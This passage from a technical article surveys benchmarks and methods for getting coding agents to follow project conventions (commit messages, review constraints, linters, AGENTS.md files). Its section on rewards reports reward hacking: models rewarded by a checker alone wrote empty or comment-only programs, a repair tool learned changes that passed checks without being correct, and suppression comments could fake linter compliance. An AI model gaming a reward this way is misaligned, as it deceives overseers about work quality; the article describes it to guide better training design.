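| `Made Truncator keep HTML entities.` | Satisfied |
| `Add truncation to Truncator.` | Violated (tense) |
| `Added truncation to Truncator` | Violated (period) |
| No commit | Inapplicable |

These cases show how the model interpreted the rule, but not whether that interpretation is correct. If the model had wrongly assumed that Django's rule required imperatives, it could have written a checker and five cases that agreed with each other and were all wrong.

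The researchers therefore compared the checker's verdicts on tense with their own reading of 3,661 commit subjects that agents had written for Django. The two agreed on all but 14. In 13 of those, the checker accepted "Fixed" in the ticket reference although the description after it was imperative, as in `Fixed #123 -- Add truncation to Truncator.`

Most of the other checkers had a less thorough review. Two engineers examined a sample of 150, and from their verdicts the researchers estimate that about 87 percent of the 823 are correct. Most of the disputed cases involved checkers that apply a rule too widely, so they can report violations where the rule isn't relevant. The researchers did not correct or remove any checkers after this review, so SWE-CC's figures are approximate.

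### What the agents did

The 500 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of real bugs that uses only tests to judge repairs. For SWE-CC, agents also had to commit their work and write a pull request description. Dang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Each model worked in two agent setups, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, which let it run commands and edit files.

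Every agent attempted each task under two conditions. In one, the prompt gave the web address of the project's guidelines and told the agent to read them before starting. In the other, it told the agent to read a local file that listed the project's policies. The main measure is:

compliance rate = policies followed / policies that applied and could be judged

With only the address, agents violated 43.1 percent of applicable policies, although they fixed the bug in about 83 percent of runs. Supplying the policies raised compliance by an average of 8.75 percentage points. The effect varied greatly by subject, as these averages across the two setups show:

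| Subject of the policy | Compliance with the address | Compliance with the local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84% | 86% |
| Tests | 69% | 73% |
| Git and commits | 62% | 89% |
| Pull requests and releases | 38% | 55% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 18% | 29% |
| All policies | 57% | 66% |

Agents were told to fetch the guidelines but tried to in only 28.9 percent of runs. They got any policy text in only 12.6 percent, partly because the setups cut off long output. Most of the 57 percent compliance must therefore have come from general habits, the task prompt or the surrounding code.

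The figure of 43.1 percent also depends heavily on policies about AI-assisted contributions, such as a requirement to disclose which tools a contributor used. The published category figures imply that these policies account for about a fifth of the verdicts but almost two-fifths of the violations. Without them, the violation rate would be about 33 percent. An agent cannot satisfy some of these policies on its own. For example, a project may require someone to certify that a person has read and understood the change.

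A high compliance rate can also mean that an agent did less. In one comparison, a one-line commit with no pull request text triggered six policies and satisfied all of them, while a fuller submission triggered 24 and satisfied 23, so it scored lower. Because all the tasks are bug fixes, 304 of the 823 policies did not apply in any of the 8,000 runs.

### Rules that other projects don't share

Only 12 of the 823 policies had a close match in another project. Dang and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the main words in two policies:

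similarity = words in both policies / words in either policy

A score of at least 0.6 counted as a match. This measure misses rules that mean the same thing but are worded differently, so the true number of shared rules is probably higher than 12. For example, "Add a regression test" and "Every fix needs a check that fails without it" would score close to zero.

Some projects have directly conflicting policies. Django requires an issue number in commit messages, and Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. A model that always followed the more common practice would be wrong in one of the two projects. More training data could make it more confident about what most projects do without helping it recognise the exceptions.

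The results by subject fit this explanation. Before being given the policies, agents followed 84 percent of the applicable ones on language and framework style, where ordinary Python habits are often enough, and supplying the policies hardly helped. Supplying the policies on Git and commits raised compliance with them by 27 percentage points. A project's choices about commit messages are often arbitrary, so an agent that hasn't been told them has few ways to infer them other than reading earlier commits.

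High compliance with style rules doesn't show that an agent can tell deliberate conventions from tool by-products. For example, Django requires code to pass Black and several other tools, and an agent can meet the Black requirement just by running Black.

### Constraints from code reviews

SWE-CC can't include a rule that nobody has written down, like the one about timeouts in `parceltrack`. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from requests that reviewers made in real pull requests. The researchers use language models to find a requirement in a review, then build a similar situation in a suitable project. This produced 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects.

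In one task, a function that exports data for the statistics program Stata accepts unsupported data types without warning. The agent has to make it raise an error, with the additional constraint that the message must name the unsupported type, such as `complex128`. One test checks for the error and another checks the message.

Each task also comes with two sample repairs. Both fix the bug, but only one satisfies the constraint. Running the tests on both confirms that a repair can satisfy the constraint and that fixing the bug doesn't automatically do so.

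When the prompt stated the constraint, four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, and 221 of them (34 percent) broke the constraint. When the prompt left it out, about 346 of 706 passing repairs (49 percent) broke it, according to a calculation from the published rates. Stating the constraint improved compliance, but the models fixed fewer bugs. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so part of either difference may be chance.

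SWE-Gate is a better test of following a reviewer's request than of following a project's conventions. Its constraints often come from one project and are applied to code in another, where nobody may ever have asked for them. It also excludes requests about formatting and naming, the kinds most easily confused with tool by-products.

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps each constraint in the project where reviewers raised it. Its benchmark, SWE-SHIELD, links 495 bug reports and other issues from six projects to 1,787 design constraints. One constraint requires a Django file-locking function to handle only the error that occurs when another process holds the lock, but an agent's patch handled every operating system error.

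On the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, agents passed the tests more than 70 percent of the time but satisfied every applicable constraint only 33 to 43 percent of the time. They broke at least one constraint in 36 to 43 percent of cases, and no constraints applied in the remaining cases. Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it followed the constraints, with an association of at most 0.12 for any agent on a scale from 0 to 1.

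After an agent wrote a patch, the researchers gave it the relevant constraints and asked it to revise the patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37 to 31 percent, and no model's rate fell below 30 percent.

Three language models judged these patches by majority vote and agreed with human experts on 81 percent of a sample. Yu and colleagues also found that some patches the projects' developers had approved didn't fully follow the constraints. Reviewers may have missed the violations, or a request in one review may never have become a rule for the whole project. SWE-SHIELD excludes simple style rules, so it offers little evidence about formatter output.

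### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a broader benchmark, which tests whether maintainers would merge a solution. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain. The criteria cover correctness and design, and some concern expectations that the prompt doesn't state, such as reusing existing code and following project conventions.

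*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains the grading method, which version 2.0 largely keeps. Tests and linters check what they can, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion whose failure would make a maintainer refuse to merge the change. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

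One task in the first version asked for every warning in a program to be printed with a function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output was the same, but this violated a blocking requirement because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line. That criticism would make sense even if the project had no such rule.

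On version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2, released two weeks later, scored 49.1 percent, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. A mergeable solution can still lose points for style, so these scores aren't the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. They also combine bugs, incomplete work and broken conventions, so they don't measure how often a model followed a project's rules.

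### Finding the cause of a violation

Suppose an agent working on Django writes the commit message `Add truncation to Truncator`, which violates the project's policy on commit messages. The agent may never have found the policy, may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it but written an imperative anyway because imperatives are more common in its training data. All three produce the same violation, so a compliance rate doesn't show which one occurred.

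SWE-CC's two conditions show that not finding the rules was part of the problem. In mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K2.5 opened the local file in only 43 percent of runs, and its compliance rose by 1 point. GPT-5.6 Luna always opened the file in that setup, and its compliance rose by 15.8 points. The local file also restated each rule as a short, separate instruction, so some of the gain may have come from clearer wording.

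SWE-Gate states the constraint in the prompt, so violations can't come from a failure to find it. They could still come from misreading, a strong habit or the difficulty of writing code that satisfies both requirements.

A more informative comparison would use an easy rule and change one thing at a time. An auditor could create a new project with no earlier commits to copy, and ask an agent to fix small bugs in it. The invented results below show how many of 200 commit subjects are in the past tense:

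| What the agent receives | Past tense |
|---|---|
| No rule | 10 |
| A link to a guide that contains the rule | 70 |
| The same rule in the prompt | 150 |
| The rule in the prompt, with correct and incorrect examples | 170 |

The first row shows that the agent uses the imperative 95 percent of the time by default. Moving the rule from the guide to the prompt adds 80 correct subjects, so the agent often failed to find the rule or take it in when it was in the guide. Adding examples produces another 20, which suggests that some errors came from misreading the rule. To check this, the auditor can ask the model in a separate session to judge a few commit subjects against the rule. If it judges them correctly, it has probably understood the rule.

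That leaves 30 violations. As in the test with quotes, a second rule can help show whether the agent broke the first rule because the other form is more common, or because it sometimes ignores any instruction and does what it would have done anyway. The second rule should be equally clear but not go against a habit. For example, if an agent with no rule uses dashes and asterisks equally often for lists in pull request descriptions, the second rule could require dashes.

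If the agent ignores instructions at the same rate for both rules, then:

violation rate = share of runs that ignore the rule × share of default choices that break it

For the past-tense rule, 0.15 = share ignored × 0.95, so the agent ignores the rule in about 16 percent of runs. If it ignored the rule about dashes equally often, it would break that rule in 8 percent of runs, or 16 of 200. Carelessness is enough to explain the 30 past-tense violations if the agent breaks the dash rule about that often. If it breaks the dash rule only once or twice, a tendency to use the more common form is a better explanation.

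The auditor should then repeat the test with the rule in a long list, because an agent that reliably follows a single rule may still overlook it among many others. SWE-CC, for example, has 167 policies for the plotting library matplotlib.

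## Preparing training data and instructions

An agent that writes `Add truncation to Truncator` despite Django's rule may be repeating a habit from its training data. Corpus builders can change that data, while users can change the model's input and which tools run after it writes.

### Leaving, normalising or varying the layout

A corpus builder can leave every file's layout as found, run one formatter over all the files, or vary the layout on purpose.

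Leaving formatter output unchanged takes no extra work and preserves the connection between a project's layout and its settings. But the output of popular formatters then dominates the data, so a model may default to their style when the context gives few other cues.

Running one formatter over all the training code gives the model fewer patterns to learn, but it also erases real conventions, such as using one quote style for data and another for text. JetBrains withdrew Black from its completion feature after the suggestions clashed with users' own code. Normalising is safer on a temporary copy, for example to find duplicate files that differ only in layout.

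To vary the layout, a builder makes several copies of a project, each in a different style and with the settings that produce it. One copy of `parceltrack` might keep Black's defaults, while another has these settings for Ruff's formatter:

```toml
[tool.ruff]
line-length = 100

[tool.ruff.format]
quote-style = "single"
```

The copies have the same content, so only the settings and the surrounding code predict which quote style comes next. Each copy has to be consistent, because mixing styles at random would teach the model that quotes are arbitrary rather than that they should match the project. Near-duplicates use up training time, but a few may be enough, since Pan and colleagues changed how models laid out their code with just 50 examples.

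A sensible order is to leave the code's layout unchanged, test the model on matched projects, and add copies with varied layouts only if the model imposes one style on projects that use another.

### Removing, down-weighting or labelling generated files

Most builders try to remove generated files. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of open coding models from ByteDance, gives a reason besides saving space: the repetitive blocks in such files "may introduce rigidity during pretraining". But programmers often call generated modules, and a model that has never seen one may guess wrongly what a module like `shipment_pb2` contains. The filters also miss some generated files and discard some files that people wrote.

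Down-weighting means showing the model generated files less often. In Savenkov's corpus, 28 percent of the lines are generated. If a builder kept a random tenth of them, the share would fall to:

2.8 / (72 + 2.8) ≈ 3.7 percent

This also limits the damage from a faulty filter, because any kind of file it wrongly flags becomes rarer but doesn't disappear. The model still isn't told why these files look different.

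A label before the code, such as `origin: generated by protoc from shipment.proto`, supplies that hint. A model can then learn to associate two-space indents and names like `BuildTopDescriptorsAndMessages` with the compiler. The labels need an "unknown" value as well as "generated" and "written by people", or every generated file that the filter misses will be labeled as written by people. Files like Django's `settings.py`, which mix generated and handwritten code, should also be labeled "unknown".

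A builder can also let the model read a generated file without training it to predict the contents. This suits `shipment_pb2.py`, which a model needs to use but should never write.

### Keeping reviews, configuration and history

A corpus of source files alone leaves out most of the evidence that distinguishes deliberate conventions from tool by-products, though it is smaller and raises fewer privacy problems than one that includes people's conversations. Configuration files are the easiest evidence to restore because they are short and already in the repository.

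Commit history takes more work to prepare. The ByteDance team collected 74 million commits from 140,000 well-maintained repositories, about 100 billion tokens after processing. In each example, the model must predict the change from the commit message, the project's README, its directory structure and five relevant files. The model can learn from such an example that someone renamed `fetchStatus` to `fetch_status`, but not that a colleague had asked for the new name, unless the commit message mentions the review.

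*LintEval* (2026), a benchmark for repairing code that a linter has flagged, offers some evidence that linter warnings are worth keeping in training data. The researchers trained small models on 1,196 programming problems in three ways. Some models learned to produce cleaned-up code from the original code and its linter warnings. Others saw only the problem and learned to write either the original code or the cleaned-up code. Training with the warnings raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score for removing warnings from 9.5 to 85.0 percent. Training on cleaned-up code alone made models generally tend towards cleaner code, but didn't teach them to make controlled edits in response to a warning.

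The comparison favours the first method, because its training examples had the same form as the test. Even so, it suggests keeping each `parceltrack` review thread as a sequence: the call without a timeout, the reviewer's objection, any reply, and the revised call. The thread about the local test server should also stay in, since it's the only example of an exception.

### SwallowCode: applying sanctions to a corpus

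A builder can also apply sanctions to code that nobody reviewed. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues did this in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) to make SwallowCode, a Python corpus of 16.1 billion tokens. They took files from The Stack v2, the collection used to train StarCoder2, discarded those with low Pylint scores, and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite the rest.

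To measure the effect of each step, they trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 50 billion more tokens. Code made up 16 percent of these tokens, and only the code differed between runs. They tested the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Step | Effect on the corpus | Gain on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Remove files with syntax errors | About 41 million samples fall to 37 million | About 1 point |
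| Remove files that score below 7.0 out of 10 | 36.7 million samples fall to 24.1 million | More than 1 point |
| Rewrite to criteria from Google's Python style guide | Clearer names, docstrings, type annotations, error handling | 7 to 9 points |
| Rewrite as self-contained code | Missing parts filled in, slow algorithms replaced, trivial examples expanded | 5 to 6 points |

The linter step discarded a third of the samples for a small, inconsistent gain on HumanEval, where one point is fewer than two problems. After 10 billion tokens, the model trained on the linted corpus scored 35.0 percent, one point below the model trained on the unlinted corpus, but it was ahead at the next three checkpoints.

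Nor did the linter enforce most of the conventions people argue about. Fujii and colleagues switched off Pylint's checks on naming, line length, function docstrings and import order. They left on the check for indentation, which by default expects four spaces. Pylint's score is:

score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + all other messages) / statements

Suppose a correct file has 100 statements, 60 of them inside functions, and uses two-space indentation. Pylint issues 60 indentation warnings and gives the file a score of 4.0. A filter that requires a higher score then removes the file, even though its developers may have agreed on two spaces and enforced that convention for years.

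Some of the gain may come from removing files with many comments rather than from the linter's own checks. To remove files that were mostly text, Fujii and colleagues multiplied each file's Pylint score by one minus the proportion of its tokens that were comments. A file with a score of 7.5 and 10 percent comments therefore ends up with 6.75 and fails.

The rewriting steps helped much more, but HumanEval measures whether code works, not whether it fits a project. The gains also have several possible causes. A much larger model rewrote the code, so some of its skill may have passed to the smaller model along with the style. HumanEval's problems consist of a function's first line and a docstring, so adding docstrings to the corpus made the corpus more like the test.

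On another benchmark, MBPP, the style rewrite lowered the score by about 10 points. Some of MBPP's tests call functions with unusual names, such as `differ_At_One_Bit_Pos`, and these tests failed if the model trained on rewritten code defined `differ_at_one_bit_pos` instead. Fujii and colleagues concluded that MBPP was unsuitable for their purposes and dropped it. For an auditor of conventions, this result may be the most useful in the paper, because it shows a model applying a naming style even where doing so breaks the program.

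The rewriting also makes one company's guide look like universal practice. The criteria came from Google, but the prompt didn't mention Google or specify whose conventions it meant by "consistent with naming conventions". The rewriting model had to choose the conventions, and Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may reflect that model's naming preferences. A builder who rewrites code can limit this problem by labelling the new version and keeping some of the original projects intact.

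### Linter results and reviews as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score comes from a linter, the model can learn to pass the linter's checks without writing better code.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, saw this in early experiments. When they rewarded a model only for code in which an automatic checker found no defects, it learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. They then combined the checker with tests:

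reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the checker finds no defect and 0 otherwise, α sets the balance between the two parts, and code that doesn't run gets −1. For one set of Python problems the checker was MyPy, which looks for type errors and missing type annotations. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Reward during training | Passes all tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
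|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the MyPy reward alone, this model lost only a few points on the tests. A model with half a billion parameters did far worse, passing the tests on 4.4 percent of problems even though it passed MyPy on 99.8 percent.

The combined reward prevents empty programs, but it still trains the model to apply one rule to all projects. Python doesn't require type annotations, and many teams don't use them. A model rewarded thousands of times for adding them may add them everywhere.

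*BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar reward for a ByteDance tool that repairs linter errors in Go. The model received 0.3 points if the repaired code compiled and another 0.7 if the linter no longer reported the error. It increasingly made changes that passed both checks without being correct. Once developers were using the tool, the researchers added about 4,000 fixes that people had committed, and scored the model's repairs on their similarity to those. In one rejected repair from the live system, the model fixed an integer overflow warning but also reworded an error message and added a return statement.

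They also subtracted 0.1 for each unnecessary block of edits. The share of repairs with more blocks than errors fell from 7.6 to 1.7 percent, while the share that compiled and passed the linter stayed at about 84 percent. However, a model could avoid the penalty by putting several unnecessary changes into one large block. Better evidence comes from senior engineers, who judged 73.7 percent of the tool's repairs in production accurate at first and 84.8 percent after weeks of retraining on feedback.

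*MetaLint* (2025) uses linter results in a way better suited to local conventions. Each task states one rule, and the model is rewarded for finding the lines that the linter flags for that rule. The model practises applying a rule it has just read, as it will have to in an unfamiliar project.

Rewards based on reviews are harder to design, because no program can check whether a comment is right. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) tries two substitutes: the comment's similarity to a human reviewer's, and how much it helps a second model make the change. The models improved on both. But a comment can be easy to carry out even if nobody in the project wants the change.

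In *Sphinx*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid human comments because these vary so much in relevance and clarity. They have a language model write a version of a change, compare it with the code the project merged, and turn the differences into a checklist. They reward the model in training for covering the checklist in a review and penalize length, since a longer review can cover more items by luck. The method targets differences in meaning and structure, but two versions can differ without either being at fault, and the merged code may owe its form to a tool or to chance. The checklist therefore can't show that anyone would have objected to the differences.

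The gaming in these experiments is typical. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and found that models often exploit a single automatic measure of quality. Kadam also reran ten of the methods with equal computing budgets and compared them with a simpler one, which generates several answers and picks one using a ranking based partly on an analyzer. Extra training, and repeated repair using an analyzer's feedback, beat this simpler method only on the analyzer's count of problems.

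Anyone who uses a linter as a reward should therefore combine it with tests, state the rule in the prompt, and include projects where the opposite rule applies. The linter should also ignore suppression comments during training, because a model could otherwise earn the full linter reward by adding `# noqa` to every offending line. The final evaluation should use a measure that was not part of the reward.

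### Formatters, settings and instruction files

Someone who only uses a model can't retrain it, but can often fix layout easily by running the project's formatter on the output. If the project uses Black, for example, it then doesn't matter which quotes the model tends to use. If the project has no formatter, the model should be instructed not to run one.

The model also needs the project's settings. An agent can open `pyproject.toml`, but a completion tool in an editor receives only what its developers send it, so the developers should include the line length and quote style.

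Other expectations can go in an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`, which most agents read at the start of a session. These files tend to be long. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, reports a median of 818 words, with more than 3,000 in a tenth of projects.

Studies have mostly found that context files such as AGENTS.md do little to help coding agents succeed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without the developers' context files. The files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent, which could be chance, and raised costs by up to 19 percent. Files the agents wrote themselves slightly lowered the success rate. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and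 Codex. The agents failed because they couldn't design or connect the code properly, and knowing more about the repository wouldn't have helped.

The evidence conflicts on how AGENTS.md files affect agents' token use and running time. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), agents with such a file wrote 20 percent fewer tokens on average and finished 20 percent sooner. Part of the drop in tokens came from a few runs with very high token use, and the median fell by 17 percent.

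These studies mainly measured whether agents completed their tasks, but people write conventions down for other reasons, and there Gloaguen and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. But repository overviews didn't help agents find the right files sooner. The researchers recommend including only requirements that the README doesn't already cover, such as unusual conventions.

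However, agents don't follow every line. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote scripts to check whether 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories followed instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they never followed. The study can't show how much of the compliance was due to the files, because agents might have done some of the same things without them. The SWE-CC experiment did have a comparison, and supplying the policies raised compliance by about 9 percentage points.

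Better wording may not close the gap. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) finds that the effect of writing style varies across agent and model combinations, so phrasing that helps one may not help another.

A check that runs outside the model is more dependable than a rule in the prompt. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that turns the rules in an instruction file into programs and runs them while the agent works. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), compliance was 88.3 percent with these checks and 67.0 percent when the same rules were only in the prompt. So a rule that a linter can enforce belongs in the linter's configuration.

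Leaving such rules out of `AGENTS.md` also leaves less to go out of date. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports Xu and Wu's finding that agents followed an outdated instruction file in about 90 percent of their choices. If the developers of `parceltrack` wrote "wrap lines at 88 characters" and later changed the formatter's setting to 100, agents would probably keep wrapping at 88. A rule can also be wrong from the start. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of what these files claim about a project's architecture, found that existing code already broke many of the rules when they were added. It advises developers to label the rules that are goals.

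### A plan for `parceltrack`

*TellOnce* (2026), a system that learns rules from users' corrections, sorts them by how they can be checked, a method that also works by hand. It uses a program to check simple rules without exceptions and a language model to check rules that need interpretation. If a rule is clear but can't be checked reliably, it stays as written guidance. If a rule's meaning is unclear, the system neither shows it to the agent nor checks it.

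For the five regularities in `parceltrack`, the plan would be:

| Regularity | Teach it in training? | State it in `AGENTS.md`? | Leave it to a tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double quotes | No | No | Yes, Black |
| Lines of 88 characters | No | No | Yes, Black |
| Function names in snake_case | Yes, with the two review threads | No | Yes, a Ruff naming rule |
| Names ending in `_pb2.py` | Only as labelled, generated context | No, only how to regenerate the files | Yes, the compiler |
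| Explicit timeouts | Yes, with all twelve review threads | Yes, with the reason and the exception | Partly, Ruff's S113 |

Files that contain double quotes or long lines stay unchanged in the corpus, with a note that the project runs Black. "No" in the second column means that nobody rewards the model for either pattern or describes it as a rule.

To enforce snake_case, the developers can turn on Ruff's rule N802, which reports function names like `fetchStatus`. Models already tend to write snake_case in Python, so a line in `AGENTS.md` would add little. If a function has to match a name in an outside library, the developers can add a comment that suppresses the rule and gives the reason.

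The compiler adds the `_pb2.py` ending automatically, but an agent may still try to edit the file, or Black may reformat it. The developers should exclude these files from Black and Ruff and mark them as generated in `.gitattributes`. Each file already has a notice at the top against editing it, but an agent can't learn from the notice which command this project uses to regenerate the file.

Timeouts need the most work. Turning on S113 would catch most omissions, and since the reviewers already ask for timeouts, they would probably agree to it. But the rule recognises only calls through certain libraries, such as `requests`, and it can't tell whether ten seconds is a sensible limit or ten minutes. Those parts have to be in writing. The whole file could be this short:

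```markdown
- Set an explicit timeout on every network call, including calls that
  don't use `requests`. A delivery company's server may never answer.
  Use 10 seconds unless the company documents a slower service.
  Calls to the local test server are exempt. Mark them `# noqa: S113`.
- To change a message, edit `shipment.proto` and run `make proto`.
- Before you finish, run `black .` and `ruff check .` and fix any errors.
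```

The developers should test the file before relying on it. They could give an agent 50 small tasks that each need a new network call through a library S113 doesn't cover, once with the file and once without. If the agent leaves out 20 timeouts without the file and 2 with it, the first instruction is worth keeping. If it leaves out one timeout both with and without the file, they can delete the general request and keep the ten-second limit and the exception, which an agent couldn't guess. If they replace Black with another formatter, they will have to change only one command in the file.
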